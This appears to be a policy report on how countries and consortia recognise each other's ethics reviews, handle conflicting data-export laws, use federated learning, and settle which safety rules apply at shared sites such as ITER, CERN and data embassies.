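Ethics committees and regulators accept each other's approvals most readily when they work to a shared standard, someone has checked the reviewers beforehand, and each can still refuse. Few arrangements between countries meet all three conditions. Australia's states accept one another's ethics reviews, although individual hospitals still cause long delays. The United States and the EU rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but only after five years of audits. Committees in poorer countries are warier because they fear having to accept richer countries' decisions without getting the same trust in return.

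### How one committee's review can serve the others

*Enhancing Reciprocity, Equity and Quality of Ethics Review for Multisite Research* (Rahimzadeh, Ambe and de Vries, 2023) describes how mutual recognition would work between ethics committees. One committee, the committee of record, reviews the whole study on behalf of every site, using agreed standards and advice from the other committees. Each local committee reads the decision and accepts it or declines to take part.

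Suppose hospitals in Toronto, Oslo and Nairobi plan a joint study, and the Toronto committee approves it. If the Nairobi committee declines, researchers can't recruit patients there, but the study can go ahead in the other two cities. An EU country can reject a reporting Member State's scientific conclusions only on limited grounds, but the Nairobi committee isn't restricted to those grounds.

The committees have to agree on procedure but not on every ethical question. All three committees might require trained members and a full check of the consent form, yet disagree about whether a large payment pressures poor patients to join. Rahimzadeh and colleagues think it would be wrong to impose one answer on every culture. They borrow the idea of equivalence from financial regulation and from data protection, where the EU can find another country's privacy rules adequate.

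National law can prohibit reliance on another country's approval or leave unclear whether it is allowed. *Streamlining ethics review for international health research* reports a survey of legal experts in which only those from Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain said that approval in the researcher's own country was sufficient, with possible exceptions for clinical trials. Most of the experts knew of no official ruling on how their country's requirements applied to foreign research, so they could only predict what the law would allow.

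### Reciprocity, delegation and federation

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international coalition that promotes the sharing of genetic and medical data, set up a team to reduce repeated ethics reviews. The team focused mainly on studies that analyse data from several countries, which carry less risk of physical injury than drug trials. It distinguished three forms of recognition.

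| Form | How it works | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Institutions or governments accept each other's completed reviews | PERSPECTIVE, a breast cancer project in which each institution approved tailored agreements | Committees can still reach incompatible decisions |
| Delegation | They agree beforehand which existing committee will review for everyone | Agreements between health ministries in the International Cancer Genome Consortium | A refusal stops the study everywhere |
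| Federation | They create a joint committee with members from several places | A children's research committee serving several Canadian institutions | Members must agree on rules and share power fairly |

Delegation is similar to lead-site approval, but in a federation the sites take part in the decision, so they may find it easier to trust.

GA4GH's *Ethics Review Recognition Policy* (2017) lists what a committee's review process should include before committees elsewhere rely on it:

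- Public rules, adequate authority, and independence from institutional, commercial and political pressure.
- Enough money and staff.
- Trained members with expertise in health-data research, or access to outside specialists.
- Diligence in making decisions and communicating them.
- Procedures and forms that are as similar as possible across committees.
- Scrutiny in proportion to a project's risks, benefits and complexity.
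- A public register of committees, written reasons for refusals, and decisions that other committees reviewing the project can see.
- Fair treatment of applicants, including a chance to be heard and to ask for a decision to be reconsidered.
- Continued oversight of research after approval.
- Outside monitoring of the committee's procedures, and published summaries of its decisions.
- Expertise on vulnerable groups whenever a study uses their data.

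The GA4GH policy leaves mandatory local rules in force. If a country required new consent for reusing old blood samples, researchers there would still need it, whatever a foreign committee had decided. GA4GH issued a second version in 2020, but the policy remains voluntary.

Many countries would struggle to show that their committees meet these requirements. Nakada, Hasthorpe and colleagues (2019), in *Recommendations for promoting international multi‐site clinical trials*, surveyed experts in 31 countries, mostly in Africa and Asia. Only ten had a national system for accrediting ethics committees, though 23 required training for members. A foreign committee deciding whether to trust a review would often have no official assessment of the committee that conducted it.

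Institutions also worry about liability. According to the University of Tasmania, whose researchers took part, the GA4GH team discussed whether a hospital could be liable for harm after accepting a decision it did not make. GA4GH's policy treats this as an ordinary legal risk that institutions can manage through contracts and insurance. That may reassure a large university more than a small hospital with no legal department.

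### Australia's National Mutual Acceptance scheme

Australia has a scheme for recognising ethics approvals within the country, but not every study can use it. *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research* (Barnett, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) describes one that could not. Researchers wanted to survey nurses about hand-washing in 50 hospitals and had to deal with 24 ethics committees. The approvals cost about A$348,000, or 38% of the budget. One committee knew that another had already approved the study but still asked for 30 paper copies of the application, more than 7,000 pages in all.

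Australia's National Mutual Acceptance scheme began in November 2013 for clinical trials, expanded to all research on people in December 2015, and now includes all eight states and territories. The rules are in Safer Care Victoria's *National Mutual Acceptance* (2024). Only committees certified by the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), the country's main public funder of medical research, may review for other sites. They apply the same national statement on research ethics and should decide within 60 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers.

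Public hospitals agree not to have their own committees repeat the review. But each hospital decides whether it has the staff and facilities for the study and whether the legal and financial arrangements are acceptable. Research can't begin there until the hospital's chief executive or their delegate authorises it. Private hospitals can choose whether to accept a review under the scheme.

The states have also kept some decisions for themselves. South Australia repeats the ethics review of the earliest drug trials, including those that give a drug to people for the first time. New South Wales sends such trials in adults to the committees of one named organisation. Four jurisdictions require a particular local committee to review research focused on Aboriginal people. Even within one country, governments have been less willing to rely on outside reviewers where the physical risks are high or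 a community has special reason to want a say.

For *Evaluation of the National Mutual Acceptance*, Davies, Armstrong and Fitzpatrick (2018) surveyed 149 researchers and research administrators in Victoria and interviewed 21. Participants agreed that the scheme had reduced duplicate ethics reviews. But hospitals kept their own forms and procedures, and 56% of those surveyed said the scheme did not influence how hospitals worked.

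Official figures cited by Davies and colleagues show that in 2015–16, committees met the 60-day target for 89% of trials when the time applicants took to answer questions was excluded, but only 46% of trials had approval within 60 calendar days. If a committee spent 40 days on a trial and the researchers took 30 days to answer its questions, the review would count as on time even though it lasted 70 days.

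The hospitals' own checks can add as much time again. *The ethics approval process for multisite research studies in Australia* (Haas, Boughtwood and Quinn, 2019) describes a genetic-testing programme that obtained approval at 28 hospitals. The median wait for a hospital's permission was 59 days, with a range of 4 to 221. Many hospitals re-examined scientific and ethical questions that the reviewing committee had already settled. Staff time spent on approvals cost A$831,850.

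Contracts caused much of the delay. Hospitals that had already signed a joint research agreement gave permission in 25 days, compared with 75 for the others. The programme moved money for testing from three slow hospitals to sites that were ready, so patients at the slow hospitals missed the chance to take part. Accepting another committee's ethics review does little to speed up a study if lawyers at every hospital still negotiate separately.

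According to *The Australian clinical trial landscape* (2024), health services still reported long and inconsistent approvals. The May 2026 federal budget provided A$15.8 million for reforms, including the design of a new accreditation scheme for ethics committees (Inter-Governmental Policy Reform Group, 2026). The group's members were still discussing the next steps for accreditation in June, according to its August newsletter.

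### How the EU and the United States recognise factory inspections

Drug regulators have gone further than ethics committees in recognising foreign reviews. Under an EU-US agreement, an Italian inspector can check a factory in Italy that makes pills for both markets, and the FDA can use the report instead of sending its own team. The agreement covers manufacturing standards, such as clean equipment and reliable records. Each side still decides whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell.

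The United States and the European Union first agreed to recognise each other's inspections in 1998, but that part of the agreement was never fully implemented. A 2012 American law gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspectors. In 2014 the agency began observing audits of EU countries' inspectorates by officials from other EU countries. It also studied each country's laws, inspection reports, training records and rules on conflicts of interest. The European Commission assessed the FDA in turn.

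The revised arrangement took effect in November 2017, when the FDA recognised eight national authorities. It added the others as it finished assessing them, ending with Slovakia's, the last of the 28, in July 2019. The process took five years from the first audit and 21 from the original agreement, even though both sides had experienced inspectors and similar manufacturing standards.

The agreement excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs. At first it also left out plasma-derived medicines and human vaccines, which the two sides planned to consider later. In 2023 they extended recognition to many veterinary medicines.

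Both sides kept the power to inspect, so the FDA can still visit a European factory. It can also reject a particular inspection report if, for example, the report contains serious inconsistencies or a medicine from the factory turns out to be defective. Either side can suspend its recognition of a single authority by giving objective reasons in writing, so if the FDA lost confidence in one country's inspectors, it could stop relying on them without ending the arrangement with the rest of the EU.

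Australia's scheme and the inspection agreement share three features that probably explain much of their success. Reviewers apply a common standard, an outside body checks the reviewers before anyone relies on their work, and the accepting side can still refuse that work. Two examples are too few to show that all three features are necessary. Factory inspection is also easier to standardise than ethics review, because inspectors mostly examine physical conditions and records, while ethics committees have to judge which risks are worth taking.

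### The fear of one-way recognition

Dove and Garattini (2018), in *Expert perspectives on ethics review of international data-intensive research*, interviewed 25 experts, including three from Africa. African participants feared a double standard in which their committees would have to recognise Western decisions but Western committees would not recognise theirs. They also asked whether international projects would strengthen African research or simply take data out of the continent. Even a formally mutual agreement could result in one-way recognition if sponsors always chose a committee in a rich country to lead the review.

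During the pandemic, the COVID-19 Clinical Research Coalition, a network that promotes research for poorer countries, examined whether countries should recognize each other's ethics approvals. For its ethics group, Rahimzadeh reviewed the literature and held discussions with 12 members and colleagues from several continents. Many saw local review as one of the few protections against exploitation by wealthy sponsors. Their mistrust had deepened after people in poorer countries joined vaccine trials but rich countries received most of the early doses. Rahimzadeh and colleagues tentatively concluded that international mutual recognition was premature.

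Others doubt that local review protects people as well as its defenders believe. Some of Dove and Garattini's interviewees called local context a "cloak" for committees that wanted to keep control, and a Dutch participant asked for evidence that local context mattered. Committees may also have financial reasons to resist centralised review, since *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* (2026) lists lost income among the concerns about it. A Ghanaian expert thought a committee near the research site would notice problems that a distant one missed, but admitted that nobody had tested this.

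Neither study can show how common these views are, because both samples were small and seven of Dove and Garattini's 25 interviewees were Canadian. But a committee can refuse a voluntary agreement without proof of exploitation, and one that expects never to lead a review has little reason to give up its own review.

Dove and Garattini's interviewees favoured federation, which uses a joint committee, more often than the other two forms. The African Vaccine Regulatory Forum, which the World Health Organization founded in 2006, works similarly. Representatives of the countries where a vaccine trial will take place assess it together using common guidelines. National authorities then recognise the joint decision, but local ethics committees can still opt out.

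In July 2020 the forum reviewed a COVID-19 vaccine trial with representatives from 14 African countries, 12 of which reached a decision in less than 25 days. The forum had hoped to finish its joint ethics review within ten working days. Countries were free to ask further questions outside the joint process, and some caused delays by doing so even when the sponsor had already answered them. The review still showed that African countries could cooperate quickly without a rich country in charge.

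### Entry through the weakest reviewer

Under mutual recognition, one careless committee can let a bad study into many places. Suppose ten committees recognise each other's approvals. Nine of them would catch a certain dangerous flaw 90% of the time, and the tenth only half the time. The average detection rate is 86%, but a sponsor that knows which committee is weakest can apply there and have an even chance of getting a study with that flaw approved, and the other nine will accept the approval.

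The right to decline reduces this danger only if local committees read the approved study closely, but if every committee does so, much of the time saved is lost.

Nakada and colleagues warn that researchers could try several committees until one approves, as American investigators did with a fictitious surgical gel. In *Exploring views of South African research ethics committees on pandemic preparedness*, most participants were cautious about accepting each other's reviews because committees differed in expertise and experience. Davies and colleagues found that Australian applicants kept to one committee they knew, and interpreted this as a lack of trust in the national system. Applicants clearly do use their freedom to choose, though choosing a familiar committee is not evidence that it is lenient.

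The EU-US agreement limits a company's freedom to choose its inspectorate because a factory's location normally determines who inspects it. Switching inspectorates would mean moving production, which costs far more than applying to another committee. The FDA also assessed each European authority separately, so a weak inspectorate could not gain recognition just because its country belonged to the EU. Neither side has to accept the other's inspections of factories in third countries. If the FDA had to, an Indian factory could get its products into the American market through whichever European inspectorate was least demanding.

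Ethics committees could copy some of these protections by assigning reviewers instead of letting sponsors choose them, and by telling each other about earlier refusals. Accreditation might help exclude the weakest committees, but several of Dove and Garattini's interviewees worried that it would reward paperwork more than good judgment. They knew of no sound evidence that accreditation alone protects participants better. A committee's standards can also fall after it passes an audit, and suspending its recognition then would not by itself protect people already enrolled in studies it approved.

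## How do research consortia handle conflicting data laws?

Research consortia mostly avoid conflicts between data laws instead of resolving them. They choose partners under one legal system, leave sensitive records in place and analyze them there, or drop a country from the study. The EU has gone further among its members by assigning most cross-border data cases to a lead regulator, which the other regulators can overrule. But none of these measures helps much when one government orders a disclosure that another forbids.

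### Why data laws conflict more than ethics rules

Ethics committees rarely set conflicting requirements that make it impossible for researchers to comply with all of them. In 2016 Edward Dove, who coordinated the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) team on ethics review, complained that international projects needed several approvals that were "often duplicative". Duplicate approvals waste time, but a researcher can usually obtain them all and follow the strictest conditions.

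Data laws conflict more often because some require disclosures that others ban. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand records that American cloud companies hold abroad. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official permission. An American cloud company that received a demand for records in Shanghai could not obey both laws without that permission.

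Researchers face milder versions of this problem. The FDA may want to inspect patients' records at a foreign hospital, and the NIH expects many of the genetics projects it funds to deposit their data in shared archives. If the law where the patients live forbids the transfer, researchers who obey it risk losing the drug's approval or the grant.

The laws also have different purposes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data law since 2018, protects individuals, so a patient's consent or thorough anonymisation can sometimes make a transfer lawful. Newer American and Chinese rules protect state security, so a patient's consent cannot override them. Even within Europe, consent to join a study differs from consent to the use of one's data, and Wierzbicka and colleagues note that this difference can cause disputes when researchers share data across borders.

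### Export limits in the EU, the United States and China

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area. A transfer is simplest when the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a finding that the destination's data protection is equivalent to the EU's. Without one, the sender normally signs a standard contract in which the recipient promises European levels of protection. Since a 2020 ruling by the EU's top court, the sender must also check whether the recipient's government could override those promises.

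In the invented project, the German hospitals could send records to London because Britain has an adequacy decision. They could send them to California if the company had joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a scheme for American companies that commit to European-style rules. No Gulf state has an adequacy decision, so the company would need the contract and the legal check before it trained on the records there. Wherever the records went, the hospitals would also need a lawful reason to share them.

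Data can count as transferred even if the files stay on the same server. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 in a case that mainly concerned employees in China who could view European users' data stored elsewhere. William Fry's *A Record-Breaking Year* lists the lack of appropriate safeguards for transfers as one of the breaches. TikTok has appealed.

A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts access to bulk sensitive data by six countries of concern, including China and Russia, and by companies and people closely tied to them. Americans may not sell or license bulk data to any of them, or make supplier, employment or investment agreements that give them access to bulk genetic data. The rule exempts federally funded research and many clinical trials. But the NIH, also in April 2025, barred institutions in the six countries from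 its restricted data archives.

China's rules on human genetic resources, issued in 2019 and made more detailed in 2023, bar foreign organisations from collecting Chinese genetic samples. They need a Chinese partner, and the joint project needs official approval or, for some clinical trials, registration. In 2015, under earlier rules, the science ministry ordered the sequencing company BGI and a Shanghai hospital to stop an unapproved project with Oxford University and destroy the material and data they had not yet sent abroad.

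| | EU (GDPR) | US (Justice Department rule) | China (genetic resources) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Individuals' rights | National security | National security and control of a national resource |
| Recipients affected | Anyone outside the European Economic Area | Six countries and those tied to them | Any foreign organisation |
| Size threshold | None | More than 100 people's genomes or 10,000 people's health data | Security review for genome sequences of more than 500 people |
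| Does removing names help? | Yes, if nobody could reasonably identify the people | No | No general exemption |

Suppose a privately funded consortium wants to combine 600 genomes from each of Germany, the United States and China. If it pools them in China, it may breach the American rule and will struggle to satisfy the GDPR. If it pools them in Germany or the United States, the Chinese genomes need a security review. The partners can obey all three laws by keeping the three sets of data separate, so the laws do not truly conflict, but they can make a shared database impossible.

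Such limits disrupted a search for genes linked to type 2 diabetes that the NIH and Finnish researchers had pursued since the 1990s. *Science* reported in 2019 that Finland's public health institute had stopped sending data after the GDPR took effect, because the NIH could not give the guarantees the institute wanted. The standard contract lets patients sue the recipient in European courts, and the NIH cannot waive the US government's immunity from such lawsuits. The later Data Privacy Framework does not solve the problem, because only organisations under the authority of certain American regulators, mostly companies, can join it.

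### Recognition and a lead regulator under the GDPR

The EU recognises other countries' data protection rules through adequacy decisions under the GDPR, often without asking for equivalent recognition in return. Japan and the EU recognised each other's rules in 2019. Adequacy decisions can also end suddenly, as when the EU's top court struck down arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020. Each time, thousands of companies lost the legal basis for their data transfers. The EU-US agreement on factory inspections is less fragile, because either side can suspend a single inspectorate without ending the whole agreement.

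The GDPR uses a version of lead-site approval for enforcement inside the EU. A company active in several member states deals mainly with the data authority of the country where it has its main European establishment. That authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national authorities, settles the dispute by a binding vote. In an emergency, another authority can impose temporary measures in its own territory for up to three months.

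The invented company has no office in the EU, so it would have no lead authority, and German, French and Polish regulators could each investigate it. A foreign developer therefore has a reason to open an office in an EU country, perhaps one whose regulator it expects to be sympathetic.

### Did companies choose Ireland for its regulator?

Ireland leads many of the largest cases because Google, Meta, TikTok and other technology companies have their European headquarters there. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, said that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The Irish regulator replied that it had concluded about 65% of the cross-border complaints it had handled as lead by the end of that year. The two sides counted different things, since a complaint can be concluded without a ruling against the company.

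Most cross-border complaints to Ireland's Data Protection Commission end in a settlement. The regulator concluded 208 such complaints in 2025, up from 145 in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Of these, 163 were resolved amicably and only six by decision, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026). A settlement may give the complainant what they wanted, but it doesn't establish whether the company broke the law. Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* adds that 53 cross-border inquiries were still open at the end of the year.

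Ireland's large fines do not disprove the charge of leniency, because a regulator responsible for the richest companies will naturally impose some of the largest fines. Irish fines have totalled €4.04 billion since 2018. In 2025 Ireland issued four fines worth nearly €531 million, while France issued 84 worth €486 million, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. TikTok's fine accounted for all but €773,000 of that year's Irish total.

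Ireland's data protection authority was more lenient than its peers in two cases, and the EU's dispute procedure corrected it. In 2021 it planned to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but the fine was €225 million after the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) intervened. In 2022 it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the United States, but the EDPB required one, and in 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion.

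The EDPB made no binding decisions of this kind in 2024 or 2025. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* says the board sees this as a sign of growing consensus. Ireland may have become stricter, or the other authorities may have become less willing to dispute its decisions. The number of disputes is not enough to tell which, and it does not cover cases in which Ireland has yet to draft a decision.

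The regulator attributes some of its difficulties to workload and lawsuits. New cases of all kinds rose by 45% in 2025, and companies brought more court challenges to its cross-border inquiries. The regulator had 295 staff and a budget of about €29 million. It has also acted on AI. In 2024 it took X to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using some of the data. The following year it opened a formal inquiry into X's AI training.

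There is less evidence that companies chose Ireland for its regulator. Google and Facebook set up there long before the GDPR, and low taxes and an English-speaking workforce would explain the choice. When Italy's data authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI had no European establishment, so any national authority could act. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, which gave it a single lead regulator. That would be an advantage even if the regulator were strict.

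A new procedural regulation should make it harder for authorities to delay. An authority that receives a cross-border complaint must pass it to the presumed lead authority within six weeks, and the EDPB can settle disagreements about which authority leads, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross-Border Processing Complaints*. The lead authority then normally has 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to a year more for complex cases. Matheson's *New Era for Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* notes that the regulation covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, so it will not speed up Ireland's existing inquiries.

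### The Biotech Act's limit on national health-data rules

A lead regulator cannot make the law uniform, because the GDPR lets each EU country add its own conditions on the use of genetic, biometric and health data. One country may require patients' consent to the use of their data in a trial, while another accepts a different legal basis. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* cites such differences among national data authorities as the reason the proposed European Biotech Act would create a single legal basis for data in drug trials.

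The proposal's text, available from the Council of the EU, also contains a stronger measure, a new Article 93(7) of the Clinical Trials Regulation. It would stop countries from keeping or adding "further conditions, including limitations" on personal data in trials. Countries could no longer require separate consent under data law, although patients would still have to consent to the trial itself. This is the opposite of adopting the strictest standard, because the EU rule would become a maximum as well as a minimum.

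The main objection is to how this clause combines with Article 93(6), which would let a sponsor reuse trial data for other trials or scientific research. EUREC, CPME and CIOMS argue that sponsors would gain broad rights to reuse data without having to be more open about it or share the data with other scientists, while governments would lose the power to add safeguards. They want both paragraphs redrafted and warn that the current version could damage public trust.

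*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 3/2026* (2026), issued by the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, is more favourable. It supports the single legal basis and makes no recommendation about the ban on national conditions. But it calls one permitted purpose for reuse, "fostering the innovation capacity of European medical research", overly broad. A sponsor might argue that training a commercial AI model fits that description. The opinion recommends a narrower purpose, more information for patients, and replacing names with codes wherever possible.

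If the clause becomes law, each country will still check for itself whether a trial complies with data law. In MediaLaws' *Biotech Act*, Sergio Sulmicelli calls the single legal basis real progress but argues that sponsors may have to document their safeguards in more detail than before. The clause would not help the hypothetical company, because the German records come from ordinary hospital care, not a drug trial.

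### Sending the model to the data

Consortia can avoid many data transfers by leaving records with the institutions that collected them. In federated analysis, researchers send a question to each site and receive only a summary, such as the number of patients over 60 who had a stroke. Federated learning uses the same approach to train a model. A coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the model, and each hospital trains it on local records and returns the updated model or just the changes.

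The coordinator then averages the results, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records. Suppose a hospital in Munich has 6,000 records and one in Seoul has 4,000. After local training, one of the model's numbers is 0.50 in Munich and 0.30 in Seoul. The new shared value is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 0.42. The coordinator sends the averaged model back, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

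In 2021, Ittai Dayan and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* how 20 institutions in several countries had used the method to train a model without having to send patients' records to one another. The model predicted how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. On a standard measure of accuracy, it scored on average 16% higher than models trained at a single site.

Removing the transfer of records does not remove most other duties:

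| Duty | Records go to a shared site | Model goes to the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer rules for the records | Apply | Don't apply, provided outsiders cannot view the records |
| Legal basis and any ethics approval | Needed | Needed |
| Agreement on who is responsible | Needed | Needed, often between all partners |
| Security | Mainly at the shared site | At every hospital and for everything it sends back |
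| Checks on the finished model | Needed | Needed |

The model updates that hospitals send back can also reveal personal data. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed that someone who saw the changes from a training step could sometimes reconstruct the images or text used in it. Hospitals can encrypt their updates so that the coordinator sees only the total, or add random noise, though noise makes the model less accurate. The finished model may also memorise records. In December 2024 the EDPB advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so exporting the model could still count as exporting personal data.

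The American and Chinese rules cover giving foreigners access to data as well as sending it to them, so a consortium can't assume that both governments will accept foreign software running on local records. It would need to show who controls the software and what leaves the site.

Federated learning would suit only part of the invented project, because no hospital has the computers for a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. The company could train the main model in the Gulf on text from other sources, then have German hospitals train a small medical add-on locally. If the add-on required a copy of the whole model on site, the hospitals would also have to protect the model's valuable weights from theft.

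The European Health Data Space, an EU system for reusing health records, is another way to keep data in place. From 2029, outside users with a permit should be able to work on records inside a secure computing environment and take away only results that contain no personal data. Training AI is one of the permitted purposes.

### How AI consortia have assigned responsibility

BigScience, a research project that began in 2021 and trained the BLOOM language model in 2022, handled text from many countries. More than 1,000 researchers took part, and BLOOM covers 46 human languages. BigScience described itself as neither a consortium nor an incorporated body, so it could not take legal responsibility for the data, and participating institutions had to do so instead.

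Yacine Jernite and colleagues set out the group's plan in a 2022 paper. Institutions called data hosts would store text from their own regions and make it available under agreements with the people or organisations that supplied it. A separate body would coordinate the hosts and help them apply common rules. Each host would follow its local law, and people who wanted their text removed would know whom to ask.

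BigScience carried out only part of this plan before training began. The researchers needed all 1.6 terabytes of text in one place, so they assembled it for Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. This made French and EU law the most important for the training run, wherever the text had come from. The group later gave outside researchers conditional access to parts of the collection instead of publishing all of it.

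OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025 and is building open language models for all the EU's official languages, avoided much of the problem through its choice of partners. Its 20 universities, companies and computing centres are all in the European Economic Area, so they can exchange personal data without using the GDPR's rules on transfers outside the area. Partners that jointly decide how to use such data must agree which of them will answer requests from the public and meet the GDPR's other duties.

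This arrangement works because OpenEuroLLM does not need American, British or Asian partners and can use public supercomputers in Europe. The invented company would have to move its training run out of the Gulf and its research team out of London to copy it.

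## Can a treaty or contract decide which rules apply at a shared site?

Governments can decide by treaty which safety rules apply, and they have made almost opposite choices at two large laboratories. The ITER fusion project in France must follow French nuclear-safety law. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border, writes its own safety rules, which both host states check. A contract between companies can also require them to follow one country's standards in another, but it binds only those who sign it. Treaties and draft laws on foreign-run data centres deal mostly with control of data, so a site could be under a foreign country's law without anyone inspecting the AI trained there.

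### ITER and the French regulator

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor being built in southern France by China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Under Article 14 of its founding agreement, the ITER Organization "shall observe applicable laws and regulations of the Host state" on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and related subjects. France is the host state but not a party to that agreement, because Euratom, the European nuclear community, signed for Europe. A separate 2007 agreement with France gave the project privileges and immunities there, but Article 14 still binds it to French safety law.

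France authorised the reactor in 2012. A year later its nuclear regulator, ASN, set "hold points", stages of construction that ITER may not begin without approval. One of these stages is welding together sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will surround the fusion reaction. ITER considers that step irreversible. It applied for permission on 1 February 2021, and the regulator had a year to decide.

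On 25 January 2022, a week before the deadline, ASN wrote to ITER about the application. *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022) explains why the regulator would not release the hold point. It wanted more evidence that the concrete slab under the building could bear the actual weight in extreme conditions, and that the shielding would protect people from radiation. It also wanted to know how welders would join two vessel sections whose edges did not match the design. Perrier, who heads ITER's safety department, called such requests a normal part of the process. Bernard Bigot, then director-general, hoped for approval without delaying assembly.

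ITER lowered the first section into the reactor pit in May 2022, which the hold point allowed. By the end of the year, it had found that the problems were larger than first thought, with corrosion in the thermal shields as well as defects in the vessel. All three sections delivered so far needed repairs. ASN demanded a completely new file and criticised "a lack of safety culture" in how ITER had handled some of the defects. The repairs would have delayed the project even without the regulator, but the hold point prevented ITER from welding faulty sections together while the regulator's questions remained open.

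ITER then reorganised its management and drew up a new schedule, under which it will prove the reactor's safety in stages and start using its full fuel mixture in 2039. In *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (2025), its director-general, Barabaschi, writes that the project has regained the regulator's trust. ITER now plans to put all nine sections in place before welding them together. The sixth went into the pit in July 2026, according to Fusion for Energy's *ITER's Vacuum Vessel comes together* (2026).

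ASNR, the regulator that replaced ASN, inspected the ITER site five times in 2025 and found that ITER was not paying enough attention to the effects of its many technical changes (ASNR, 2026). ITER still needed permission to weld and planned to apply for it during 2026.

Host-state law can also fit a new technology poorly. France had classed ITER's vacuum vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category that comes from conventional reactors, where pressure is the main force on the structure. In ITER, electromagnetic forces matter far more. In April 2026 the regulator agreed to exempt the vessel from the pressure rules while continuing to oversee it under nuclear-safety law, according to the ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026). Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) warns that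 other fusion machines could also end up under rules written for conventional reactors.

ITER's legal arrangement is close to lead-site approval. Seven members, including the United States, China and Russia, accepted that one French authority could stop their joint project. They could accept this because France already had detailed nuclear law and experienced inspectors. The same clause would achieve little for an AI laboratory in the invented company's Gulf host state, because that state has no law on frontier models.

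### How France and Switzerland supervise CERN

CERN's accelerators cross the French-Swiss border near Geneva. Until 2011, CERN had separate agreements with France and Switzerland, so different radiation rules applied to the French and Swiss parts of what was technically a single installation. When CERN (2010) asked its governing council to approve an agreement to replace them, it argued that the site needed one set of rules and one system of supervision.

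The three-way agreement, *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2011), lets CERN write those rules. CERN submits them to the French and Swiss authorities, who certify the rules if they give guarantees equivalent to those of national law. The authorities must also take CERN's operating needs into account. This resembles mutual recognition, except that the two countries judge an organisation's rules instead of each other's.

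The authorities and CERN meet at least twice a year and agree on a programme of visits. After each visit, the authorities write to CERN, which must answer their observations and requests. CERN must also report significant radiation incidents without delay. The authorities accredit the service that measures workers' doses. According to ASNR, French and Swiss officials made two joint visits in 2025, covering emergency management among other subjects, and found CERN's practices satisfactory.

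The host states also measure radiation themselves, with monitors on the site and outside it, so they need not rely entirely on CERN's figures. CERN estimates that nobody living nearby received more than 0.01 millisieverts in 2024, less than a hundredth of the legal limit. Supervising AI in this way would be harder. Instruments outside a data centre might show how much electricity it uses, but inspectors would have to test the model itself to find out whether it can explain how to make a weapon.

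France and Switzerland have less power over CERN than the French regulator has over ITER, where work at a hold point cannot start until the regulator approves it. CERN has immunity from legal jurisdiction and its premises are inviolable, as CERN (2017) sets out in a presentation on its governance. The host states keep the right to protect their own security, which includes asking CERN to suspend operations. If the parties disagree about what the agreement means, the president of CERN's council can try to settle the matter before it goes to an arbitrator.

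Under CERN's safety policy, where CERN has no rule of its own, French law applies on the French side of the site and Swiss law on the Swiss side. A new hazard that CERN's rules don't cover would therefore still be subject to any national law that covers it.

### From Estonia's data embassy to the Saudi hubs

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that is in one country but operates under the law of another. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such agreement in June 2017. Estonia keeps much of its public administration online and wanted copies of essential records, such as its population and land registers, outside its borders in case of a cyberattack or invasion. It keeps them in a data centre belonging to the Luxembourg government, whose officials may not enter the Estonian area without Estonia's permission.

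Estonia and Luxembourg needed a treaty because the international rules on embassies did not clearly cover a server room far from any diplomats. Luxembourg gave up little by agreeing not to inspect the room, because stored copies of Estonian land records pose almost no danger to people in Luxembourg. A powerful AI model may pose a greater danger to people in the country that hosts it.

Saudi Arabia proposed a much broader version in April 2025. The draft would create three types of hub, each a data centre or a separate section of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025).

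| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A foreign government | An approved company | An approved company incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Users | That government only | The operator and its subscribers | The operator's customers |
| Governing law | The foreign government's | That of the foreign country behind the hub | That of the approved country where the customer is based |
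| Treaty with Saudi Arabia | Needed | Needed | Not necessarily |
| Courts | Depends on the treaty | Depends on the treaty | Those of the customer's country, for the customer's content |
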